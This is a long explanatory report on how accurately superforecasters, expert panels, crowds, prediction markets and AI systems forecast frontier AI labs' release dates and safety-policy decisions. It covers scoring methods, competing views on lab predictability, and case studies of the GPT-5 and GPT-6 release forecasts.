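# Expert Forecasts of Frontier AI Labs' Release and Policy Decisions: Accuracy and Biases

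## What is being forecast, by whom, and how it is scored

Frontier labs are the few companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Forecasters assign probabilities to what these labs will do next, such as a 70% chance that a lab releases its new model by the end of June, or a 10% chance that it drops a safety promise within the year. When the date arrives, anyone can compare the forecast with what the lab did. The methods come mostly from forecasting tournaments on world politics, where researchers have years of scored predictions to learn from, while forecasts about labs have a much shorter history.

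### The decisions

In a public release, a lab opens a model to anyone who signs up, and forecasters estimate whether and when it will do so. In a restricted release, the lab gives the model only to selected users, either before a public release or instead of one. A lab can also keep a model only for its own staff. Outsiders may not know that such a model exists, so a forecaster may never find out whether a prediction about it was right.

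The other decisions depend on safety frameworks, which labs began to publish in September 2023. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. METR, the evaluation group that first proposed such policies, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contain capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve provide for updates to the policy itself, which matters when forecasting whether a commitment will last.

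The frameworks started out as voluntary, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability thresholds. A "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" model could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development.

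So declaring a threshold reached is a decision with consequences, and it can take weeks. In early August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It slowed the model's development and told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) followed on 18 August with news of a two-week pause, the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety. The formal designation came on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. (A forecast that OpenAI would declare the threshold reached by the end of August would have been right or wrong depending on which announcement counted.)

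Labs also rewrite their frameworks. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pause commitment, a promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, calls the new text substantially updated, while Anthropic presented the revision as keeping what had worked and improving the rest.

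Forecasters also predict how governments will respond. On 12 June 2026 the US government used an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic had already released them. Restricting a released model and blocking a model's first release are different events, and a forecaster could easily get one right and the other wrong.

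### Why a decision is unlike a benchmark score

Much AI forecasting concerns benchmark scores, such as the share of FrontierMath's mathematics problems that the best model will solve by a given year. Thousands of researchers and a great deal of computing power raise these scores, and no single person can slow the rise much. Forecasters can also extend the trend in past scores.

A small group of people makes a lab's decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the outcome. A forecaster has to guess how these people will judge the matter and what they will learn before the deadline. They can also reverse their decisions. Astra's development slowed because of internal evaluations whose results outsiders could not see until OpenAI chose to describe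 them.

Labs and officials can also read the forecasts and change their decisions in response. If a prediction market puts 85% on a release in May, a rival might bring its own launch forward to April, and the first lab might then move too. Or officials might see a high probability that a lab will release a dangerous model and step in, so that a forecast that was accurate when made turns out wrong. Such reactions are more a possibility in principle than a documented habit of any lab, but forecasts of scores on a mathematics benchmark are much less exposed to them. For these reasons, a good record of forecasting AI capabilities is only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting labs' decisions.

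### The forecasters

Superforecasters are usually defined as people with a top record in past forecasting tournaments. Most of them finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The company Good Judgment adds strong performers from its own public forecasting site. In 2015, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could separate events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). However, the questions were mostly geopolitical.

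Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of AI, its industry or its policy. They may understand a lab's incentives far better than superforecasters do, but many have never had a prediction scored.

Open crowds forecast on websites such as Metaculus, where anyone can enter a probability and revise it later. The site combines the entries into a community prediction that gives more weight to recent ones. Metaculus also tracks a smaller group of top professionals, its Pro Forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* treats them as a separate and higher standard.

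Traders on exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket bet money on their forecasts. A contract might pay one dollar if a lab releases a model by a set date and nothing otherwise. A price of 60 cents then implies a roughly 60% chance of release by that date. Millions of Americans use these two exchanges, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

AI systems have only recently joined the field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the best AI system was statistically level with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a running test that compares the two. The comparison is less reliable because the institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest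 with hundreds of entrants, for the first time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises a different objection, that some AI systems may largely be repeating market prices. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment's business is human superforecasting, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objection is fair. When a question already has a market, copying the price is an easy way to score well, but it adds nothing for a reader who can see the price. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* argues that top humans and AI systems have both underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. That evidence concerns capabilities, and neither ForecastBench nor the Metaculus Cup was built to test forecasts of lab decisions.

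These groups overlap. The start-up FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth in the Metaculus Cup, also trades on Kalshi with a portfolio that began at $100,000. When forecasts from a market, a crowd and an AI system all give a 70% chance of a release, the three forecasts may reflect a single opinion.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, is the largest ongoing effort to collect experts' forecasts about AI. Murphy and colleagues describe 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. Twenty of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

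The panel receives five or six questions roughly once a month. Depending on the question, panellists give the probability of an event, a single best estimate, or quantiles, which are values that they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of falling below. They also explain their reasoning, and wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three surveys. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster 90. Experts earn $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year of surveys, plus any prizes for accuracy.

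The surveys have kept to their schedule fairly well. The ninth closed on 10 June 2026 and the tenth ran from 16 June to 7 July, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Panellists can edit their answers only for a short time, whereas a Metaculus user or a trader can react within minutes to a leaked launch date. A fair comparison therefore uses the Metaculus or market forecast from the days when the panel was answering.

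The panel's five regular categories of question are inputs to AI, capabilities, adoption, impacts and broad scenarios, so questions about lab decisions come up only occasionally. People at leading labs are also underrepresented, making up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who responded. The institute reweights the answers to correct for this, which barely changes the overall results, but reweighting cannot supply the knowledge of insiders who did not respond. Several panellists also skip certain questions because they have inside information.

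### Base rates and the Brier score

A forecaster usually starts from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before. For example, a forecaster might estimate the chance that Anthropic revises its safety framework within a given six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates version 1.0 to September 2023, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, just under 34 months later. Two of the revisions in between, 2.0 and 3.0, got a new whole number. If such revisions arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in six months is about 30%. Counting the smaller updates as well gives at least five revisions and a chance of about 60%. Either base rate can be reasonable, depending on what the forecaster means by a revision. The forecaster then adjusts it for how present circumstances differ from the past.

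The Brier score measures how close the final probabilities came to the outcomes. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

Suppose someone gives three labs chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 of releasing a model by the end of the quarter. The first two do and the third does not.

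| Release question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap | Squared gap if always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Lab B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Lab C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Average | | | **0.07** | **0.25** |

The forecaster scores much better than someone who always answers 0.5. But if the third lab had also released its model, the last gap would have been 0.64 and the average 0.27, slightly worse than always answering 0.5. With only three questions, one surprise can reverse the ranking, and many forecasting records on lab decisions are not much longer.

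Squaring the gap rewards honest forecasts. If a forecaster believes the true chance is *p* but reports *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. A big prize for first place can undermine this incentive, as Murphy and colleagues note, because a contestant who needs to stand out gains by exaggerating. The second term is uncertainty that remains even when the forecaster is honest. It is largest, at 0.25, for an even chance and close to zero for a near-certainty. A score of 0.07 may therefore be excellent on hard questions and poor on easy ones, and two forecasters' scores are directly comparable only if both answered the same questions.

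ForecastBench now reports the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score on which always forecasting 50% earns 50% and perfect foresight earns 100%. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* confirms that the rescaling does not change the rankings.

Calibration measures how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 80% of the releases given an 80% chance should take place. Checking calibration takes dozens of forecasts at similar probabilities, since a single miss at 80% doesn't show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being informative. If labs meet their announced dates 60% of the time, someone who gives every lab a 60% chance of meeting its date will be perfectly calibrated but won't help predict which labs will be late.

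### Forecasts of a date

A forecast of when something will happen, such as a model's release, should give several dates and the probability that it happens by each. For example, LEAP's median expert gave a 25% chance that a major government restricts a model's release by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The middle date is the median, and the outcome should fall between the outer two half the time.

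The simplest check is to measure how far the actual date fell from the forecaster's median, but this doesn't account for how confident the forecaster was. Two people might both give month 4 as their median for a model's release, while one gives months 2 and 8 as the 25% and 75% points and the other, more confident, gives months 3 and 4.5. LEAP scores such answers with a rule that penalizes the distance between each point and the outcome. At the 25% point, the penalty is 0.75 for each month the forecast was too late and 0.25 for each month it was too early. These penalties are reversed at the 75% point, and both are 0.5 at the median.

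If the model comes out in month 5, the cautious forecaster's penalty is 2.0 and the confident one's is about 1.4. If it slips to month 10, the penalties are 6.5 and about 8.9. The confident forecaster is penalized less when the release is nearly on time and more when it is very late, even though both forecasters gave the same median.

If an event never happens, there is no actual date to compare with the forecast. A scorer can still break the forecast into yes-or-no questions. For example, the scorer can compute a Brier score for "25% by 2028" as soon as that deadline passes.

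## Four views on how predictable the labs are

People who follow the labs take roughly four positions on whether the labs' decisions are predictable enough to be worth forecasting, and on whom to ask. A scoring rule can't settle these disagreements, because it only shows which of two forecasters came closer on a question. Most of these people would accept parts of more than one position.

### Good methods are enough

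Tournament organisers and professional forecasters mostly think that outsiders can predict labs well with the right methods. Part of their case is that pooling forecasts combines what different people know. An essay in Asterisk (2026) traces this idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices combine scattered local knowledge better than any central planner could. Before a lab's launch, one person might notice a new model's name in the company's software, another might know how long the last round of safety tests took, and a third might have followed a rival's hiring. None of them could predict the launch date alone, but an average of their forecasts draws on all three clues.

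*Two directions for research on forecasting* describes how the Good Judgment Project, the research team that first identified superforecasters, turned this idea into a procedure. Forecasters spent about an hour reading about calibration, base rates and how to revise a probability on new evidence. They then worked in teams, sharing information and dividing up the research. To combine their answers, the project gave more weight to people who had good records and updated often, then "extremized" the result by moving it away from 50%. A common formula turns an average *p* into *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ), with *a* above 1. If *a* is 2, an average of 70% becomes about 84%. The reasoning is that when several people reach 70% from different evidence, someone who had all of it would be more confident. This applies less to a launch if everyone has read the same leak about it.

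The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, plans to run LEAP for three years, according to its *Introducing LEAP*. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers the fourth survey, which asked how AI will change AI research and what this will mean for the leading companies.

Sentinel, a small organisation that watches for global catastrophes, prefers speed. Its founders' *Sentinel Funding Memo* (Sempere and Sur, 2024) says that some people are "extremely good at predicting the future on time-frames measured in months". Sentinel's software was already analysing about two million news items a week, and its forecasters came from a team called Samotsvety. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* (2022) records that the team finished first in the INFER tournament in both 2020 and 2021, though that record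 isn't about labs' decisions. In a later appeal for funds, Sentinel argued that it may choose its forecasters better than the Forecasting Research Institute does, and that it works things out for itself instead of polling experts. It was also wary of detailed scenarios that depend on many steps, because five steps that each have an 80% chance, given the ones before, have only a 33% chance of all happening.

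Two forecasts from April 2026 show the method in use. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model, Sempere (2026) reported that Sentinel's forecasters on average expected an open-source model to match it by 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. A week later they gave a 14% chance, with a range of 5% to 25%, that a cyberattack would do more than $15 billion of damage within a year. They had looked for precedents and found three, all email worms from the early 2000s. Later, discussing with a reader when Chinese models would catch up, Sentinel said they would do so "by default, if lines continue", unless a chip shortage held them back. These forecasts are about capabilities and their effects, but someone could forecast a lab's decision the same way.

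### Insiders know the answer

On one view, the few people who make a lab's decision, and their friends, should forecast it best because they have inside information. For example, an employee who has seen the launch calendar doesn't need a base rate to predict a release date.

Few writers defend this view in its pure form. Buck Shlegeris's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* gives the most careful account of what insiders know. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation whose staff often talk to lab researchers. He points out that employees can use models, or hear about them, before they are announced. OpenAI, for example, finished the main stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before releasing it. Employees also see how their colleagues react to evidence that a model is misaligned, and can judge whether those colleagues would decide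 well under pressure. This isn't secret, but it is hard to assess from outside, and it may be the most useful thing an insider knows for forecasting a lab's decisions.

Outsiders often have to guess even at what has already happened. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) is a scenario forecast of the current month. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discusses an August 2026 risk report in which Anthropic disclosed a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that it meant to keep for its own staff. Market operators also act as though private information matters. The rules of the market listed in Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?* bar anyone with material non-public information from trading, so if traders obey, the price doesn't reflect what the best-informed people know.

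One reply to the LessWrong copy of Shlegeris's essay argued that employees also benefit from running their own experiments, which teaches them more than reading everything in the company would. But another reply suggested that employees who are sure they hold the secret to some capability may disregard outside research on it.

Shlegeris thinks lab employees have a modest advantage, about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. They know mostly about their own company, and often only part of it. A lab's decisions also sometimes depend on people outside it. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #77* reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government asked it to. An OpenAI engineer may have been no better placed than a Washington reporter to predict that.

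### Incentives predict labs and promises do not

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, thinks people should give labs' safety promises almost no weight. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, he said he had never trusted the policy at all. He asked readers to lower their expectations enough this time that a similar reversal would not surprise them.

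On this view, a lab that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, and the executives who would have to honour a promise to pause can also rewrite it. The promise will therefore probably last only as long as keeping it does the lab little harm. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argues that a pause under Anthropic's policy really depended on whether the company's leaders thought it was a good idea, since they could change the policy if they didn't. Mowshowitz puts more faith in a stand that a lab takes today than in one it promises to take later. He has said that he would be proved wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at significant harm to itself.

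Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, pushed for the revision and defends policies that companies can revise. He thinks the first version of a completely new kind of policy was always likely to change a great deal, and that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. The change was not easy to make, since he began pressing for it in February 2025 and the new version took a year. He also thinks that a company that paused alone today would look alarmist and encourage its competitors.

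Karnofsky also argues that commitments change what labs do when the target is ambitious but achievable. Anthropic had committed to making its models hard to "jailbreak", or trick into giving dangerous help, particularly with biological and chemical weapons. This took work from many teams with other priorities, and Karnofsky doubts that the company would have managed it without the policy. By contrast, he saw no plausible way to meet the security requirements for much more capable models in time without pausing or something close to it.

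Neither Yudkowsky nor Karnofsky expects a lab to stop for years on its own because of a written commitment. They disagree about less demanding promises, such as publishing a risk report on schedule or keeping a burdensome safeguard switched on. On Yudkowsky's account, a forecaster should discount these too, whereas on Karnofsky's, the forecaster should first ask how much each promise would burden the lab and whether the lab can meet it. Moderately burdensome promises would therefore be the best test of the two views, because both men already expect a lab to drop a promise that would ruin it.

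Reasoning from incentives can fit almost any outcome, so it produces a forecast only if someone states beforehand which choice it rules out. One commenter on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a critical LessWrong post, suspected that its author would have found a commercial motive whether Anthropic had trained Mythos to be more inhibited or less. The same commenter called limited access new and surprising behaviour for an AI company, but it is easy to explain afterwards as good publicity or as a way to get large customers to pay more for exclusive access.

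Yudkowsky's record is hard to score. A LessWrong reader searched for a written prediction by him that Anthropic's policy was empty and could not find one. Habryka replied that Yudkowsky had clearly made such predictions aloud in 2024, in a long conversation that included Anthropic staff. Those who were there can count that as evidence, but nobody can calculate a Brier score from it.

### The record is too thin to tell

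Some people doubt that anyone has shown skill at forecasting labs' decisions, whatever the method, because they think the existing forecasting questions are too few and too low in quality to test for it. They may still believe that labs are predictable.

Forecasters have few past cases of restricted releases to work from. When Anthropic withheld Mythos in April 2026, no major developer had judged a model too dangerous for the public since OpenAI temporarily held back GPT-2 in 2019, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. If such decisions come at random, one case in about seven years is consistent with a yearly chance anywhere from under 1% to almost 50%, at 90% confidence. Counting delayed and staged launches would add cases, but they fit the category less closely.

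Forecasting questions can be badly written. The Mythos market listed by Solflare concerns an Anthropic model, but under its rules the outcome is "verified from OpenAI". The rules also bar employees of the verifying organisation from trading. Read literally, that clause bars OpenAI's staff, and only the separate ban on inside information restricts Anthropic's. Questions about safety commitments are even harder to write, because the commitments are often worded too vaguely for a yes-or-no answer.

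The Asterisk essay is by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus who now runs FutureSearch. He found dozens of AI markets, with $25 million of trading, on questions such as which lab will have the top model on a given date. He considers them too low in quality to help anyone choose a supplier or write a regulation. Kalshi's weekly market on the best AI, for instance, relies on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. He also found too few shared questions to compare the real-money exchanges with Metaculus. Comparison is also a problem for Sentinel, which publishes its own Brier score but admits that it is unclear what to compare it with, since it doesn't choose its questions for difficulty.

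*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists other weaknesses of expert surveys: selection bias, anchoring on a number already in mind, and framing effects, where the wording changes the answer. It suggests that repeated panels such as LEAP may help separate real changes of mind from noise. But LEAP has had a framing problem too. The Forecasting Research Institute revised one of its reports after the blogger titotal explained an error in how it had presented a question. Forecasters had to predict how people would later judge the outcome, which is easy to misreport as the probability of the outcome itself.

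### Where the views are compatible

The value of private information depends heavily on how far ahead the question looks. Suppose that Shlegeris's 2.5 months also holds for launch dates, although he was estimating the value of information for AI safety work. An insider would then already know the answer to a question that closes in two weeks. On a question that closes in a year, the insider would be forecasting from nine and a half months away instead of twelve. A careful outsider with a good base rate might well do better, so methods could matter more than private information at that range. Sentinel says that it forecasts on the time-scales that suit human judgement best, which would put most of its questions between two weeks and a year out.

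Base rates and incentives also overlap, because a lab's past behaviour already reflects its commercial pressures. FutureSearch forecasters predicted slower progress than *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario, did, partly because of commercial incentives at the labs. That forecast was about capabilities, but an outsider can also use incentives to forecast releases. The two approaches give different forecasts when the pressures change, for example when a government begins to threaten restrictions. The base rate is then out of date, and someone reasoning from incentives should notice sooner.

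All of this could be true even if the forecasting record is doubtful. For example, insiders may be better at short-range forecasts even if no one has the scores to prove it.

### What would count against each view

Seven points are in dispute. Three concern the labs' decisions: release dates, restricted releases and safety commitments. The other four concern the forecasters and their scores: how much inside information helps, how much prior beliefs about AI and the labs sway forecasts, what public evidence people miss because they aren't paying attention, and how much measured skill depends on how the questions were written and scored.

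A fair test needs moderately difficult questions, as *Long range subjective probability* (2016) argues about geopolitics. Asking who will be US president in 25 years is so hard that it favors the "Radical Skeptics", while asking whether North Korea or Iceland was the greater proliferation risk is so easy that it requires no special skill. For labs, asking for the exact day of a launch two years away would be too hard, and asking whether OpenAI will release any model next year would be too easy.

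With suitable questions, these results would count against each view:

| Disputed point | Good methods are enough | Insiders know the answer | Incentives, not promises | The record is too thin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release dates | Pooled forecasts made months ahead score no better than always answering 50% | Outsiders match insiders even in the final week | Labs often sit on finished models while rivals launch | The same forecasters lead across dozens of launches |
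| Restricted releases | Forecasters repeatedly give almost no chance to restrictions that then happen | Lab staff are as surprised as everyone else | A lab withholds a profitable model with no outside pressure | Cases become common enough to separate skill from luck |
| Commitments | Past revisions are no guide to later ones | Outsiders foresee revisions as early as staff do | Labs keep costly promises that they could have dropped | Independent readers agree on whether a lab kept its word |
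| Inside information | Insiders win at a year's range as well | Insiders win at no range | Knowing the people in charge helps more than knowing the business | A gap between the groups persists on shared questions |
| Prior beliefs | Pooling leaves a shared bias in place | People with the same access still split by outlook | Cynics about labs miss as often as trusting forecasters | One outlook earns better scores year after year |
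| Attention | Crowds take weeks to react to public news | Most misses come from overlooked public evidence | Close readers of labs' policies beat those who reason from incentives alone | Frequent updaters do reliably better on the same questions |
| Measurement | Apparent skill vanishes when scorers drop a few easy questions | The insiders' lead vanishes when both groups answer on the same day | Supporters explain opposite outcomes by the same incentive | Rankings survive changes in wording, period and scoring rule |

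## Release dates

Release dates are the easiest lab decisions to score, because forecasters ask about them often and the outcome is usually public within hours. In the two best-documented cases, forecasters at the end of 2023 expected OpenAI's GPT-5 about a year too early, and forecasters in autumn 2025 expected GPT-6 six to nine months too late.

### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The next day, Metaculus user H559 asked *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023), which eventually drew 1,229 forecasters.

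In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023), a round-up of forecasting news, reported that a prediction market on GPT-5 dropped in response, but that traders still didn't seem to expect a long break.

The Metaculus crowd expected GPT-5 too early. A linked version of the question, Metaculus' *When will GPT5 be announced?* (2023), closed on 31 December 2023, so it records an early forecast. The median was 25 August 2024, and the crowd gave a 50% chance of an announcement between 18 May 2024 and 10 February 2025. GPT-5 came out almost six months after that period ended.

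Forecasters would have done better by assuming that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would match the previous one. *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026), a guide to the betting on GPT-6, lists launch dates 33 months apart for GPT-3 and GPT-4. Another 33 months would have put GPT-5 in December 2025, four months too late, whereas the crowd's median was more than eleven months too early. But the gap between generations had also doubled, from 16 months to 33, and another doubling would have put GPT-5 in autumn 2028. The crowd had some reason to set both dates aside, since ChatGPT's success had brought OpenAI far more money and competition than it had when it was building GPT-4.

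The expected release date then kept moving later. In September 2024, traders in *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model*, a market on the mostly play-money site Manifold, gave a 62% chance of release before March 2025. OpenAI did launch a large new model in February 2025, but called it GPT-4.5. The market's rules counted a model with another name only if OpenAI made clear that it was the one everyone had been expecting to be GPT-5. Traders who had foreseen a big launch that winter could therefore still lose their bets.

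By April 2025, a small Manifold market on the exact month, *When will GPT 5 be released?*, had May as the favourite at 29%, followed by June at 19% and July at 15%, with August at 10%. So traders thought the release was about five months away in September and about two months away in April, and both estimates were too early.

Forecasts improved a great deal in the month before GPT-5's release. On 12 July, traders in the longer-running Manifold market gave a 24% chance of release before August and 75% before September. Manifold's *GPT-5 launches before July 31, 2025?* (2025) resolved no. In the first days of August, Polymarket traders gave a 75% chance of release by Sunday 10 August, according to Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week*. The odds had risen after Altman appeared on a podcast and posted on X, and after leaks to the press. Some people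 also suspected insiders of buying through new accounts. OpenAI released GPT-5 on Thursday 7 August 2025.

The last Metaculus forecast before the announcement had a median of 14 August, one week late. A second question, Metaculus' *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024), opened in March 2024 with a stricter test, and its last median was 12 August. OpenAI announced the model and made it available on the same day, so both questions had the same correct answer.

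The lower quartile on the announcement question was 30 July, so a quarter of the crowd's probability was on dates that had already passed by the launch. Some forecasters had probably entered a prediction and never updated it.

### GPT-6

Two weeks after GPT-5's launch, the Metaculus user exmateriae (2025) asked *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* Only about sixteen people answered that autumn. Metaculus displayed their forecast beside older questions, including on H559's page in September and November and on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) in October.

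GPT-6 Astra launched on 3 September 2026. The table compares these forecasts with the two for the announcement of GPT-5.

| Model and time of forecast | 25% by | Median | 75% by | Launch | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, end of 2023 | 18 May 2024 | 25 Aug 2024 | 10 Feb 2025 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 months too early |
| GPT-5, last forecast | 30 Jul 2025 | 14 Aug 2025 | 12 Sep 2025 | 7 Aug 2025 | 1 week too late |
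| GPT-6, September 2025 | 11 Nov 2026 | 6 May 2027 | 29 Jan 2028 | 3 Sep 2026 | 8 months too late |
| GPT-6, October 2025 | 26 Sep 2026 | 9 Mar 2027 | 15 Dec 2027 | 3 Sep 2026 | 6 months too late |
| GPT-6, November 2025 | 27 Oct 2026 | 27 May 2027 | 16 Nov 2027 | 3 Sep 2026 | 9 months too late |

GPT-6 launched three to ten weeks before the 25% point in each of the three forecasts. This miss is not very surprising, because events should arrive before a well-calibrated crowd's 25% point one time in four. The three rows record forecasts from nearly the same few people over two months, so they count as one miss.

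The size of the miss depends on what counts as a release. On 3 September OpenAI gave Astra to business users in Daybreak, its programme for approved testers, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails*. Schoon (2026) noted in the headline of *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world’s most intelligent and aligned model'* that readers couldn't use it yet. A day later the model began reaching Business and Pro customers on plans costing $100 or $200 a month, according to Hall (2026) in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI dates "GPT-6 for everyone" to 7 October. If that date counts as the release, the launch falls between the 25% and 75% points of the October 2025 forecast but is still earlier than that range in the other two forecasts.

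The betting sites defined a release differently. Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a model referred to as "GPT-6"* required commercial access for at least some users. Polymarket's rules, as displayed in BetaPoly's *GPT-6 released by…?* (2025), excluded closed betas but allowed an open waiting list, while Kalshi's counted a model as public even if it required an expensive subscription. In May 2026, when OpenAI had just released GPT-5.5, Manifold traders gave GPT-6 a 9% chance of arriving before June, and Polymarket traders gave it an 11% chance of arriving by the end of June. As traders on both sites thought likely, GPT-6 did not arrive by either deadline.

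By the eve of the launch, traders mainly doubted what the model would be called. Kalshi ran one market on when OpenAI would release Astra under any name, and another on when it would release a model called GPT-6 or higher. On the afternoon of 2 September, contracts for release before October cost about 98.5 cents for Astra and 88 cents for GPT-6. Hari pointed out that dividing the GPT-6 price by the Astra price gives traders' implied chance that Astra would carry the GPT-6 name, about 89%. The GPT-6 contract had cost 19 cents at 11 that morning and passed 80 cents at around 12:30. Hari found no public statement that explained the jump, so rumour, herding or inside knowledge could have caused it.

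Hari also gave the public record, without market prices, to six AI models. Their median estimates were 83.5% that Astra would be released before October but only 39% that it would be named GPT-6. Their answers cited the last report on the subject, which had called the name undecided, five official posts that used only "Astra", and OpenAI's recent preference for numbers like 5.5 and 5.6. This reasoning was sensible given the evidence, but Astra was named GPT-6. On whether a model called GPT-6 would come out before October, the AI models' 32% gets a Brier score of 0.46 and the traders' 88% gets 0.01. One question can't show that the traders had better judgement, especially if some of them had inside information.

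### From a monthly chance to a date

A forecaster with no leaks or hints can start with the chance of a release in any one month. If that chance is always *p*, the chance of no release in *n* months is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of a release by then is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 10% chance each month, the chance of a release within a year is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. The quartiles, where the chance of a release reaches 25%, 50% and 75%, are 2.7, 6.6 and 13.2 months.

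The monthly chance of a launch can be estimated from the gaps between past launches. The gaps between OpenAI's main numbered models from GPT-2 to GPT-5 were 16, 33 and 29 months. The average is 26 months, which suggests a chance of about 1 in 26 each month, or 3.8%. Counting from GPT-5's launch, this rate puts the median date for GPT-6 around the end of January 2027, not far from the Metaculus crowd's estimate of March to May. GPT-6 launched 13 months after GPT-5, and the same rate gives a 40% chance of a launch by then.

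However, a constant monthly chance means that a launch is as likely in the month after the previous one as in any other month, and a lab is unlikely to have another flagship ready that soon. If gaps instead follow a bell curve with the same average (26 months) and standard deviation (about nine months) as the three past gaps, the chance of a gap of 13 months or less is only about 7%, compared with 40% under a constant monthly chance. Three gaps are too few to test which assumption is better. The crowd's forecasts were in between, at somewhat under 25%.

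When there is news, the chance of release should vary from month to month. On 12 July 2025, Manifold traders gave GPT-5 a 24% chance of release before August and a 75% chance before September. If July passed without a launch, the chance of an August release was therefore (75 − 24) / (100 − 24), or 67%. The same calculation gives 40% for September and 13% for October. The decline makes sense because a model that missed two likely months probably had a serious problem.

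A forecaster may also be unsure how fast a lab is working. Suppose the lab is equally likely to be working at a pace that gives a 5% monthly chance of release or one that gives 20%. The chance of a release within a year is 46% at the slow pace and 93% at the fast one, so the overall chance is the average of the two, about 70%. Averaging the monthly chances first, to 12.5%, gives 80%, which is too high. If six months pass without a release, the slow pace becomes the more likely one, and the chance for the next month drops from 12.5% to about 9%. Similarly, each month without GPT-5 was some evidence that the project was slower than people had thought. The forecasts from September 2024 and April 2025 suggest that traders didn't adjust enough for this.

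### When the cycle speeds up

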